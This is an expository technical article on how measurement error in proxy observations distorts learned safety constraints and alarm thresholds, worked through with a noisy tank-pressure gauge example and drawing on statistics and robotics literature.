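# Learning safety constraints from noisy proxy observations instead of true states

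## True states, proxy observations and learned safety rules

A safety constraint is a condition that a system must not violate. For example, a tank must stay below a certain pressure, a pan of wax must stay below a certain temperature, and a diabetic patient's blood glucose must stay above a dangerously low level. Engineers have traditionally written such limits by hand, for quantities they could name and measure. They now often fit the boundary between safe and unsafe to data when nobody can write the limit down or when a machine's only sensor is a camera.

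The true state, written X, is the condition of the world that makes a situation safe or dangerous, such as the pressure inside a tank or the temperature of wax. The data seldom contain X, so the learner gets a proxy observation, written W, such as a gauge reading, a colour image, a score from another program or a person's rating. Statisticians have long studied what happens when someone fits a relation to W and then treats it as a relation to X. Much of their work comes from medicine, where X might be a person's usual diet and W the answers to a questionnaire. Carroll and Ruppert (2002) call such proxies surrogates. Engineers in robotics and machine learning face the same problem when they put learned safety rules on machines.

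### Safety predicates

A safety predicate is a rule that sorts states into safe and unsafe. Control engineers usually express it through a margin function, which is negative for unsafe states. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, write the failure set as F = {z : l(z) < 0}, the set of states z with a negative margin l(z). For a tank with a pressure limit of 60 bar, the margin could be l(x) = 60 − x, where x is the pressure in bar. This gives 10 at 50 bar and −2 at 62 bar.

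That rule concerns the present moment only. A robot arm swinging towards a glass may not have touched it yet and may already be unable to stop. Engineers therefore compute a second quantity from the margin, the safety value V, which is the smallest margin the system will meet from now on if it takes the safest available action at every step:

V(now) = min { l(now), max over actions of V(next) }

If V is negative, the machine will fail whatever it does. A safety filter is a program between the machine's ordinary controller and its motors that overrides the controller when V gets too low. The calculation of V starts from l, so a mistake in a learned l affects every judgement about which actions are still safe.

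Constraints also differ in strictness. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish hard constraints, which every run of the system must satisfy, from soft constraints, which limit only the expected cost. Under a soft constraint, some runs may exceed the limit as long as others stay far enough under it.

The safety predicate can apply to either the true state X or the noisy reading W, and *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) allows for both. Defining the safe set on W makes sense when the reading itself has consequences, for example when a high value triggers an emergency stop. The gap between W and X does not matter in that case, because the reading is the event to avoid. But a tank bursts because of its actual pressure, whatever the gauge shows, so for dangers of that kind the predicate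 has to apply to X.

### Learning the rule from labels or from behaviour

The more direct way to learn a safety predicate is from cases labelled safe or unsafe. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, worked with a robot arm that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must not let the wax pass 72°C. Each training example consists of an observation, the action the robot took and a label. A neural network compresses the observation into a short list of numbers, and a classifier learns to map that list to a negative value for unsafe cases and a positive one for safe cases. Cao and Bansal trained a safety rule for a simulated car in much the same way, using overhead images labelled −1 if the car had hit an obstacle and 1 otherwise.

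The other way is to watch people who respect the constraint and infer what they are avoiding. This is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, and the survey by Liu and colleagues explains it with a grid. An expert walks from a start to a goal, and the algorithm is given the goal but not the forbidden squares. It computes the shortest path. If the expert took a detour, the algorithm marks the region the expert never entered as forbidden, computes a new path around it, and repeats until its path matches the expert's. The method usually takes the expert's goals as given, because many combinations of goals and constraints would explain the same walk. Noise in the record of the walk causes further difficulties.

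### Where error enters

Error can enter a learned rule through its input features, through its labels, or through the readings it receives once it is running.

Features are the recorded quantities from which the rule predicts danger. A plant's log holds gauge readings (W) rather than the true pressures (X), so a program that learns from the log links danger to W. Even if the labels are perfect, for example because an inspector noted every real overpressure, the learned link will differ from the link between danger and X.

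Labels often come from an instrument too. In the wax experiment, Kim and colleagues used infrared images rather than a thermometer in every pan. Their software marked a frame as a failure whenever the average brightness of the wax exceeded 0.75, which corresponds to an average temperature of 72°C. That is a sensible label, but the choice of instrument can matter a great deal. Brakenhoff, van Smeden and Oberski (2023), in *Statistical Analysis*, recount how doctors in Montreal tested 162 Cambodian refugees for an intestinal parasite with two methods. The estimated share of infected people was 77.2 per cent by blood test and 24.7 per cent by stool examination, so a rule fitted to one set of labels would differ greatly from a rule fitted to the other.

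The way people give labels can also introduce error, even when every judgement is right. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), an evaluator rates whole stretches of behaviour, and the algorithm gives every state in a stretch that stretch's label. An unsafe state always gets the correct label, because it makes the whole stretch unsafe. A safe state gets conflicting labels, depending on what else happened in each stretch, and the rule will class it as unsafe if it appears more often in bad stretches than in good ones. Because this error only makes safe states look unsafe, the estimated cost of a policy never falls below its true cost. An infrared camera that misses an overheated pan makes the opposite error, since it makes an unsafe state look safe.

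The readings a rule receives in use may come from a different instrument, or a less careful procedure, than the readings it was trained on. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of blood pressure. Researchers often average several measurements taken under standard conditions, while clinics depart from the protocol depending on the time and equipment they have. A rule that fitted the researchers' data well can then misjudge risk in the clinic even though the patients have not changed.

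Brakenhoff and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers often consider noise in features less harmful to predictions than noise in labels, and they advise using features of similar quality when building and applying a model. Both points concern predictive performance in general. They are less reassuring for someone running a tank, who needs the rule to be right about the few dangerous cases, because overall accuracy can be high even when the rule gets those cases wrong.

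### Four kinds of error

It also matters how W departs from X. Four kinds of error have standard names.

| Kind of error | How X and W are related | Sensor example |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | W = X + U, where U averages zero and is independent of X | A gauge needle trembles evenly around the true pressure |
| Berkson | X = W + U, where U averages zero and is independent of W | One gauge on a shared line stands for ten tanks, whose own pressures scatter around it |
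| Systematic | W = a + bX, with the same offset a and scale b for safe and unsafe cases | A replacement glucose monitor reads a fixed amount too high |
| Differential | The size or direction of the error depends on whether the case is in fact unsafe | A camera lens steams up only when the pan overheats |

Classical error is independent of the true value, while Berkson error is independent of the recorded value. A trembling needle produces classical error, so the readings vary more than the true pressures. When several tanks share a gauge, the error is Berkson, and the pressures vary more than the readings because one recorded number covers tanks that differ. Carroll and Ruppert describe the Berkson case this way: "The real predictor is what you observe plus error." The distinction matters in practice because classical error in a single input weakens the relation that a learner finds, whereas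 Berkson error often leaves it unbiased but less precise.

Systematic error usually comes with scatter. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, write the general form as W = ψ + θX + ε, where ψ is a constant shift, θ a wrong scale and ε a random part. Classical error is the special case where ψ = 0, θ = 1 and the errors are unrelated from one reading to the next. Researchers tend to assume this case for convenience. Keogh and White mention that nutrition researchers typically treated food diaries as subject to random error only, until comparisons with biological markers gave evidence that the error also depends on how much a person really eats and on who is keeping the diary.

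The usual definition of differential error fits safety rules badly. Keogh and White use the strict sense, in which error is non-differential if the observation W gives no further information about the outcome once the true value X is known. If a gauge jams at 58 bar and "unsafe" just means that the pressure is above 60, X alone determines the outcome. The gauge's error is then non-differential in the strict sense, even though the gauge reads wrongly whenever the pressure is unsafe. The formulation of Luijken and colleagues classes this error as differential, because it lets the offset, scale and spread of the error differ between cases and non-cases. This wider sense is the useful one for safety. As the jammed gauge shows, differential error doesn't require a biased observer. Brakenhoff and colleagues list as a myth the idea that taking measurements without knowledge of the outcome rules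 it out.

### Belief over true states

A controller usually has a history of readings, which can narrow down where X is. The standard framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, each action changes the state of the world with certain probabilities. The agent never sees the state, only observations whose probabilities depend on it, and it has to choose its next action from those observations.

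Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots when it turns and whose sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. Such a robot should keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible true state given its past readings and actions. Tracking only the most likely state is not enough, because a robot that is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor should perhaps read a sign before it does anything else.

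Their smallest example has four squares in a row. The third is the goal and looks different; the other three look alike. The robot starts in one of those three with equal probability. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. It now assigns probability 0.10 to the first square, 0.45 to the second and 0.45 to the fourth. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. They are now quite unequal, even though no single observation could distinguish the three squares.

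Each update has two steps. The algorithm moves the old probabilities along according to how actions change the state, then reweights every state by how likely the new observation would be there:

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

Here b is the old belief and b′ the new one, T is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, the sum runs over all old states s, and O is the probability of observation o in the new state. O is an error model because it specifies the distribution of W for each value of X. If O is wrong, the belief will be wrong too.

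When X is hidden, nobody can check a safety constraint against it directly. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) instead checks the constraint against a predicted distribution of physical states. "Stay below 60 bar" then means that the probability of exceeding 60 bar, given all observations so far, must stay below a small threshold.

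Keeping a full belief is often impractical. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* that accurate updates need models of T and O, which are frequently unavailable. They study insulin dosing, where a sensor measures glucose but not the patient's meals or the insulin that has yet to act. Instead of keeping a belief, they train a predictor to estimate from recent readings and doses how likely each possible dose is to cause trouble soon. This saves a great deal of computation, but it makes safety depend entirely on a rule learned from proxies.

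Belief is also limited because someone must first list the right states. Kim and colleagues call a hidden but listed quantity a known unknown. For example, an engineer who knows that temperature matters can track an estimate of it and how uncertain that estimate is. A system that builds its own description of the world from colour images may leave temperature out entirely. Temperature is then an unknown unknown, and updating the belief cannot recover it.

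### A tank with a noisy gauge

An imaginary tank is enough to make most of this calculable. Its true pressure X follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 50 bar and a standard deviation of 5 bar. The tank is unsafe whenever X is above 60. The operator sees only a gauge, which shows

W = X + U

where the error U is classical: normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 bar, and independent of X. The variance of X is 25 and the variance of the error is also 25, so half of the variation in the readings comes from the pressure. That share is the reliability ratio, written λ, and here λ = 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.5. A real plant would replace so poor a gauge, but an error of this size makes the effects easy to see.

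Knowing the form and size of the error makes the tank problem easier. Work on safe optimisation, the search for good settings without trying dangerous ones, has often assumed similar knowledge. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) addresses the harder case where parts of the constraint are themselves estimates, so nobody ever observes the constraint's true value.

According to *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*, an analyst who knows the distribution of the noise can recover the relation between X and the outcome, with a more variable estimate, but cannot recover the individual values of X. The tank's operator would like to know both how danger depends on pressure and what the pressure is right now. Which errors in judging risk come from learning on W instead of X, and which of them can be corrected?

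## How measurement error flattens learned risk

Suppose the operator of the imaginary tank wants to know how far its steel wall stretches as the pressure rises. The true figure is 2 micrometres per bar. An exact strain sensor records the stretch, but the pressure readings come from the noisy gauge. A straight line fitted to the log will have a slope of about 1 micrometre per bar, half the true figure, and another ten years of logging will not correct it.

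This happens because a high reading usually combines high pressure with an upward error. When the gauge shows 60 bar, the true pressure averages 55, so the wall has stretched on average as far as it does at 55. When the gauge shows 40, the true pressure averages 45. A difference of 20 bar on the gauge therefore corresponds to an average difference of 10 bar in the tank, and the line is half as steep.

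### The attenuated slope

Let Y be the outcome, here the stretch, and let it depend on the true state in a straight line:

Y = α + βX + ε

where β is the true slope and ε stands for everything else that moves Y, unrelated to the pressure or to the gauge. The learner has W = X + U instead of X. Ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting a line, gives the slope cov(Y, W) / var(W), where the covariance on top measures how far the two quantities vary together. The top works out as

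cov(Y, W) = cov(Y, X) + cov(Y, U) = β·var(X) + 0

because the gauge's error has no effect on the wall. The bottom is var(W) = var(X) + var(U), since independent variances add. Dividing one by the other gives

fitted slope = β · var(X) / (var(X) + var(U)) = λβ

Measurement error leaves the numerator of the fraction unchanged but increases the denominator, which shrinks the fraction by a factor of λ, the reliability ratio. This shrinkage is called attenuation bias.

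Carroll and Ruppert derive the result in the same way and illustrate it with 50 simulated points, a true slope of 1 and a λ of 0.5. The line flattens. The variance of the points around it also rises, from 0.11 to an expected 0.61, because the part of X that W does not capture now looks like noise in Y. They also note that λβ is zero only when β is zero, so a test for any link between X and Y remains valid, although it needs more data to detect one.

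The ratio λ depends on the spread of the true states as much as on the instrument. If a crew kept the standard deviation of the tank's pressure to 2 bar instead of 5, λ for the same gauge would fall from 0.5 to 4 / (4 + 25), or about 0.14. A log from a well-run plant can therefore give a much flatter risk estimate than a log from a badly run one.

Attenuation of this size occurs in ordinary data. In *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, Nab and Groenwold (2021) studied pregnant women using one blood-pressure reading each, and found that a 10 mmHg higher reading was associated with 1.18 μmol/L more creatinine, a marker of kidney trouble. Repeated readings gave a reliability of 0.6, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 2.04 μmol/L. For diet and physical activity, *Generalized Linear Models with Covariate Measurement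 Error and Zero-Inflated Surrogates* gives a typical attenuation of 20 to 50 per cent, which would reduce an odds ratio of 1.5 to between 1.22 and 1.38.

Measurement error flattens curved relations even more than linear ones. Blood glucose is dangerous when it is too low and when it is too high, so a learner might fit a term in X². If X and the error are both normal and X is measured from its mean, the coefficient on the squared term shrinks by a factor of λ² rather than λ, to a quarter of its true size when λ is 0.5. Keogh and White explain more generally that classical error makes a curved association look straighter than it is.

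In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect in correlations, which weaken when either variable is noisy. If both variables have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* repeats Spearman's formula and warns that "no mere increase in the number of observations can in any way lessen" the gap between the true and observed correlations.

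### Outcome noise, more data and bigger models

If the pressure gauge is perfect but the strain sensor is noisy, the correlation weakens but the fitted slope is still right on average. The log then holds Y + V, where V averages zero and is unrelated to the pressure X. The covariance of Y + V with X is still β·var(X), and dividing it by var(X) gives β. At any given pressure, some recorded strains are too high and others too low, and with enough of them the errors cancel.

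Noise in the input does not cancel in this way, because it shifts points along the horizontal axis. Moments with different true pressures end up with the same reading, and high readings include more upward errors than downward ones. A larger log only gives a more precise average over that mixture, so the fitted slope converges to λβ instead of β, and its confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

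A more flexible model does not necessarily avoid this flattening. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting (2025) trained a neural network with more than 4,000 parameters to learn y = 2x from 1,000 examples in which x carried random error. When the error was as large as the spread of x, the network's predictions covered about half the true range of y. They covered about 90 per cent when the error was a third as large, and only about 10 per cent when it was more than three times as large. Linear regression flattened predictions by the same amount at each level of error. Penalising large weights, a standard guard against overfitting, did not reduce the effect.

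When x is noisy, the guess of y that minimises average error is close to the middle, so a network trained to minimise that error learns to guess this way, and a more capable network gets nearer to that guess. Ting points out that the resulting bias at the extremes persists even with perfectly balanced data and perfect labels, although other astronomers sometimes blame it on a shortage of extreme examples or on poor labels.

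### From slopes to yes/no outcomes

A safety predicate has a yes/no outcome, so a straight line is the wrong shape for it. Statisticians often use a probit model instead. It supposes a hidden level of danger, D = a + bX + e, where e is a standard normal disturbance, and a case counts as unsafe when D is above zero. The chance of being unsafe is then

P(unsafe | X) = Φ(a + bX)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. A large b means that the risk climbs steeply from near 0 to near 1.

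To see what a learner finds when it has only W, take X and U to be normal, as in the tank. Once the reading is known, the true state can be split into a best estimate and a remainder:

X = (1 − λ)·mean(X) + λW + R, with var(R) = var(X)(1 − λ)

Putting this into D gives a coefficient of bλ on W and a larger disturbance, bR + e, whose variance is 1 + b²·var(X)(1 − λ). A probit model always works in units in which the disturbance has variance 1, so everything has to be divided by the square root of that figure:

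coefficient on W = bλ / √(1 + b²·var(X)(1 − λ))

Two factors therefore flatten the link. The λ in the numerator also appears for a straight line, but the square root in the denominator is new, and it grows with b. With var(X) = 1 and λ = 0.5, a weak link (b = 0.2) keeps about 50 per cent of its strength, a moderate one (b = 1) keeps 41 per cent, and a steep one (b = 3) keeps only 21 per cent. This is a problem for safety rules because physical limits tend to be steep. A seal, for example, holds up to some pressure and then fails.

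Edgerton and Jochumzen (2003) study this model with Swedish data on sick leave in *Estimation in Binary Choice Models with Measurement Errors*. They explain the problem in terms of the disturbance term, which absorbs the error U when W replaces X and so becomes correlated with the input. Ordinary fitting methods rely on the two being uncorrelated.

Many programs fit a logistic curve, which has nearly the same S shape as the probit curve but no equally simple formula for the flattening. *Covariate Measurement Error in Logistic Regression* (Stefanski and Carroll, 1985) is an early statistical treatment of that case. Nab and Groenwold note that the simple factor λ is a fair approximation there if the effect is small to moderate or the error is small. Keogh and White give a closer approximation, which adapts the probit result by using a constant of about 0.59 to convert between the two curves.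 For a steep safety limit and a poor sensor, λ alone will understate the flattening.

### The tank's alarm

The tank is safe at 59.9 bar and unsafe at 60.1, so the link is a step and b is infinite. The coefficient on W is still finite, because as b grows the formula approaches λ / √(var(X)(1 − λ)). For the tank, this limit is 0.5 / 3.54, or 0.14 per bar, so the risk rises gradually with the measured pressure even though it jumps with the true pressure.

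When the gauge reads 60 bar, the true pressure is normally distributed with a mean of 55 bar and a standard deviation of √12.5, or 3.54 bar. The limit is 5 bar above that mean, or 1.41 standard deviations, so the true pressure has a 7.9 per cent chance of exceeding it.

| Gauge reading (bar) | Average true pressure (bar) | Chance that the tank is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.2% |
| 55 | 52.5 | 1.7% |
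| 60 | 55 | 7.9% |
| 65 | 57.5 | 24% |
| 70 | 60 | 50% |
| 75 | 62.5 | 76% |
| 80 | 65 | 92% |

A program that learns an alarm rule from a long log with perfect labels, and minimises the number of misclassified moments, should sound the alarm whenever the reading makes "unsafe" the more likely label. This happens at readings above 70 bar, ten bar over the real limit.

Such an alarm rarely sounds. Out of 100,000 moments, the tank is unsafe in about 2,275, but the gauge passes 70 in only about 234. About 143 of those alarms are genuine, so the rule misses 94 per cent of unsafe moments (the false-safe rate). It makes about 2,223 mistakes in all, only slightly fewer than the 2,275 an operator would make by disconnecting the alarm. Both the rule and the disconnected alarm look excellent if judged by accuracy, because each classifies nearly 98 per cent of moments correctly.

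The fit is sound, and the percentages in the table are correct for this gauge and this tank. Whether an operator should act on them is a separate question from whether they describe the effect of pressure. The alarm point of 70 comes from counting misclassifications, which treats a missed overpressure as no worse than a false alarm. It also assumes that the pressure keeps its old distribution.

### Several features at once

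With one noisy input, classical error pulls the estimate towards zero. With several inputs, some of them can move away from it.

Suppose the tank also has an exact thermometer. Warm tanks tend to have higher pressure, but suppose that temperature adds no danger at a given pressure. Pressure X and temperature Z both have variance 1 after rescaling, their correlation is 0.5, and the gauge's error has variance 1. In a linear model of danger, the true weights are 1 for pressure and 0 for temperature.

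Carroll and Ruppert give the formulas for what a learner finds. The weight on the gauge shrinks by a modified ratio:

λ₁ = var(X | Z) / (var(X | Z) + var(U))

where var(X | Z) is the variance of pressure that temperature cannot account for, here 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. So λ₁ is 0.75 / 1.75, and the fitted weight on the gauge is 0.43. Without the thermometer it would have been 0.5. The weight on the thermometer becomes

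0 + (1 − λ₁) × 1 × 0.5 = 0.29

The fitted weight on temperature includes some of the effect of pressure, because the thermometer reading carries information about X that the gauge has blurred. Using that information is sensible for prediction, but anyone who reads the weights as causes will wrongly conclude that cooling the tank makes it safer even at the same pressure. The fitted weight can also have the wrong sign: if the true weight on temperature were −0.2, the fitted one would be about +0.09, and a mildly protective feature would look like a hazard.

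The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between groups. Carroll and Ruppert consider two groups with identical outcomes at any given X but different averages of X. When X is measured with noise, the fitted model shows a difference between the groups that does not exist. For example, if two plants have equally sound tanks, noisy pressure readings could make the plant that runs at higher pressure appear to have worse equipment. The false difference disappears if X has the same average in both groups, as it would after random assignment.

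Keogh and White warn that when several features are noisy, the bias in any one of them can go in any direction. But according to an earlier paper in Ting's series, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024), attenuation becomes milder as the number of strongly correlated features grows, because together they act somewhat like repeated readings of the same quantity. This depends on the features having separate errors. If they share a source of error, like cameras behind the same steamed-up window, adding more of them helps little.

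Errors can also cause a model to select irrelevant features. In a demonstration from *BOOME*, a paper on software for gene-expression data, a probit fit that corrected for errors in both inputs and labels selected three features, with weights close to 1. A fit that ignored both kinds of error selected 82. An engineer trying to learn what makes a situation dangerous would learn little from a list that long, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of noisy inputs from that of wrong labels.

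### Berkson, systematic and differential error

The discussion so far assumed classical error. Berkson error leaves the slope of a straight line unchanged, because the average of X at each reading equals the reading, but it still flattens a yes/no rule. In the earlier example of a gauge on a shared line, suppose the tanks' own pressures scatter around its reading with a standard deviation of 5 bar. At a reading of 60, half of the tanks are over the limit, so the alarm point stays where it should be. But 16 per cent are over it at 55 and only 84 per cent at 65, so the risk rises gradually with the reading instead of jumping from 0 to 100 per cent at the limit.

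Schafer, Stefanski and Tosteson, in *A Measurement Error Model for Binary and Ordinal Regression*, studied wheezing among 231 children in Watertown, Massachusetts. They needed each child's personal exposure to nitrogen dioxide but had monitors only in kitchens and bedrooms. As a proxy, they predicted personal exposure from the indoor readings, using two other studies in which children had worn monitors. True exposures scatter around such a prediction, so the error is of the Berkson type, and the probit coefficient shrinks by a factor of 1 / √(1 + b²s²), where b is the coefficient on true exposure and s² is the variance of the prediction error. In their data b was so close to zero that correcting for this factor changed none of the reported digits. The correction would matter a great deal for a safety limit where risk rises steeply. The same factor applies whenever a safety rule takes another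 model's prediction as its input, provided that the truth scatters evenly around that prediction.

*Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* compares the effects of Berkson and classical error in simulations. The model relates workers' exposure to the rate at which they fall ill, with a true coefficient of 2. At an error variance of 0.1, the average estimate was 1.81 under Berkson error and 1.75 under classical error. At 0.8, the averages were 1.25 and 0.83, and none of the 95 per cent intervals from 100 simulated data sets contained the true value. Small errors lowered the average estimate more than twice as much when each worker's error stayed the same throughout than when workers shared an error with one another.

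Systematic error can steepen the fitted link between readings and risk as well as flatten it. A constant offset moves the curve sideways without changing its slope, so a gauge that always reads 3 bar too high needs an alarm point 3 bar higher. A wrong scale changes the slope in inverse proportion. If a gauge without scatter registers only 80 per cent of every change in pressure, the fitted slope is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, times the true slope. Readings with either fault can still rank cases correctly. Luijken and colleagues show this with the c-statistic, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. When systematic error is accompanied by random scatter, only the scatter lowers the c-statistic.

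Differential error can raise or lower the c-statistic, and their formula shows by how much. Suppose the true state is normal in both groups with variance 1, and unsafe cases average 1 unit higher than safe ones. A perfect instrument then gives a c-statistic of 0.76, and classical error with variance 1 lowers it to 0.69. If the instrument also reads 1 unit too high in unsafe cases, the c-statistic rises to 0.84, higher than with a perfect instrument. If it instead reads 1 unit too low in those cases, the c-statistic falls to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

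The gauge that jams at 58 bar is an extreme example, even though it is exact below that point. It reads 58 during every overpressure, but also whenever the pressure is at a harmless level between 58 and 60 bar. About 42 per cent of the moments at that reading are unsafe, and none are at any other reading. Because 42 per cent is less than half, the rule with the fewest misclassifications never sounds the alarm.

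### Wrong labels

Noise in a continuous outcome averages out, but this doesn't carry over to labels. An unsafe case can only be mislabelled as safe, and a safe one only as unsafe, so the errors have no opposite errors to cancel them. Let μ be the share of unsafe cases that carry the label "safe", and ν the share of safe cases that carry the label "unsafe". If both shares are the same at every value of the inputs, the chance of seeing an "unsafe" label is

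P(observed unsafe) = (1 − μ)·P(unsafe) + ν·(1 − P(unsafe)) = (1 − μ − ν)·P(unsafe) + ν

With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.05, the multiplier is 0.75. A certainly safe case appears to have a 5 per cent risk, a true risk of 90 per cent appears as 72.5 per cent, and a certain disaster appears as 80 per cent. Wrong labels narrow the range of learned risk from both ends, much as a noisy gauge does.

Faulty labels affect the boundary differently from a noisy gauge. With a perfect gauge and these faulty labels, 5 per cent of moments below 60 bar and 80 per cent of those above it are labelled "unsafe". The learned risks are wrong on both sides, but the jump is still at 60, so a rule that follows the majority of labels places the alarm correctly. A noisy gauge with perfect labels put it at 70. The majority rule fails once μ exceeds one half, because most unsafe moments are then labelled "safe" and the alarm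 never sounds. It also fails if mislabelling is concentrated near the limit, where an inspector is most likely to be unsure.

The problem is worse when inputs and labels share errors. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists this among the exceptions to the usual bias towards zero, such as when people report both their exposure and their illness on one questionnaire. In the tank example, if the log marks a moment as unsafe whenever the noisy gauge reads above 60, a program trained on the same gauge will learn a perfect step at 60 and make no mistakes on held-out data. Just above 60, it will estimate the risk as 100 per cent, when it is actually about 8 per cent.

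## When a flattened risk estimate does harm

There is a good case for leaving the flattened estimate alone, because the tank's operator never sees the true pressure. The operator needs to know how often the tank is over its limit when the gauge shows 60 bar, and a long log gives the correct figure, 7.9 per cent. The relation between danger and true pressure, which jumps from 0 to 100 per cent at 60 bar, describes the steel better, but the operator can't use it without knowing the true pressure.

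Applying the true slope to the gauge reading makes predictions worse. When the operator predicts the stretch of the tank's wall from the gauge, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 10 micrometres with the true slope and 7.1 with the fitted one. An alarm set at the true limit of 60 bar also does worse than the learned alarm at 70 bar. It makes about 7,250 mistakes in 100,000 moments, most of them false alarms, compared with 2,223 for the learned alarm.

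Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) make the same point about medical risk models in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*. A model with an error-prone predictor can still give valid predictions in the setting where researchers fitted it, and in other settings if the degree of error is similar.

The defence depends on that proviso. While the link between danger and true pressure depends only on the tank, the link between danger and the reading also depends on the gauge and the usual mix of pressures, so it changes when any of the three does. Even when none of them changes, a program can make a bad decision from a correct risk estimate.

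### Misses that cost more than false alarms

Suppose the risk at some reading is q. Sounding the alarm is then a mistake with probability 1 − q, and staying silent is a mistake with probability q. If a false alarm costs c_FP and a miss costs c_FN, sounding the alarm is the cheaper choice on average whenever

q ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a burst tank and a needless shutdown cost the same, the risk threshold is 50 per cent, which the tank reaches at a reading of 70 bar. If a burst tank costs 99 times as much, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. At a reading of W, the true pressure averages 25 + 0.5W, with a standard deviation of 3.54 bar. The risk is 1 per cent when this average is 2.33 standard deviations below the limit, which puts the alarm at a reading of about 53.6 bar.

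| Alarm point (bar) | Alarms per 100,000 moments | False alarms | Missed unsafe moments | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 234 | 91 | 2,132 | 211,000 |
| 60 | 7,865 | 6,418 | 828 | 88,000 |
| 53.6 | 30,800 | 28,600 | 128 | 41,000 |

The alarm at 53.6 sounds 31 per cent of the time, and 93 per cent of its alarms are false. Operators would dislike so many false alarms, but at these costs no alarm rule based on so poor a gauge does better. The alarm at 53.6 misses less than 6 per cent of unsafe moments, while the alarm at 70 misses 94 per cent.

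Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that a model should be trained to report calibrated risks, and that different errors should be weighted only afterwards. Counting each miss 99 times during training is equivalent in principle, because it turns a risk of q into 99q / (99q + 1 − q), which is one half when q is 1 per cent. In practice, engineers also penalise complex models, and Gans points out that these penalties pull the outputs towards the middle and can merge cases that should fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

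The argument assumes that building costs into training makes extra information less valuable to the learner, and Gans warns that this may not hold when one of the weights is larger than 1. It also assumes that someone applies the threshold correctly. An operator who ignores every 1 per cent risk would do better with an alarm that has the costs built in.

A low threshold also depends on the part of the risk curve with the least data. A log of 1,000 moments contains about 23 unsafe ones, and only about one of those has a reading below 53.6. Estimating the risk there as 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent barely affects the model's accuracy, but it changes where the alarm should be set.

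### A new gauge

If the plant replaces its poor gauge with a perfect one but keeps the learned alarm at 70, the alarm sounds only when the true pressure passes 70, which happens about 3 times in 100,000 moments. It then misses 99.9 per cent of unsafe moments, so the better sensor makes the plant less safe. The alarm at 53.6 would catch every overpressure, but it would sound 24 per cent of the time when 2.3 per cent would be enough.

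Swapping the gauges the other way is also harmful. A program that learned from a perfect gauge would set the alarm at 60, and on the noisy gauge that alarm misses 36 per cent of unsafe moments.

In their 2019 study of changing measurements, Luijken and colleagues simulated such swaps for a model with one predictor. They used a million cases and paired an exact version of the predictor with an error-prone one in three ways. They checked calibration with the calibration slope, which compares predicted and observed log-odds. A slope of 1 is correct, a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

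When the researchers fitted a model on error-prone values and also predicted from error-prone values, its calibration slope was 1, as the defence of flattened estimates implies. The slope fell below 1 when they fitted on exact values and predicted from error-prone ones, and rose above 1 when they did the reverse. They conclude that miscalibration comes from the change in measurement between fitting and prediction, not from measurement error itself.

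They then ran smaller simulations, with 2,000 cases for fitting, 2,000 for testing, and some error in every measurement. These results are for random error alone, averaged over several error sizes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

| Measurements in use, compared with those in fitting | c-statistic, fitting → use | Calibration slope in use | Brier score, fitting → use |
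|---|---|---|---|
| Less precise | 0.745 → 0.655 | 0.38 | 0.204 → 0.257 |
| Equally precise | 0.700 → 0.700 | 1.00 | 0.217 → 0.218 |
| More precise | 0.655 → 0.745 | 3.11 | 0.230 → 0.220 |

The bottom row corresponds to the tank with its new gauge. The model ranks cases better than before and its Brier score improves, but its predicted risks are badly wrong. About half of the simulated cases had the outcome, so with a slope of 3.11, a predicted risk of 80 per cent corresponds to an actual risk of nearly 99 per cent. With the slope of 0.38 in the top row, the same prediction corresponds to an actual risk of about 63 per cent.

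An engineer who tracked only the Brier score could miss the problem. In the million-case comparison, a model carried over to new measurements scored about as well as one refitted to them. The carried-over model's more extreme predictions improved one component of the score by about as much as their miscalibration worsened the other.

Differential error produced similar results. When cases with the outcome had noisier measurements during fitting but not afterwards, the c-statistic rose from 0.66 to 0.71 and the slope was 1.86.

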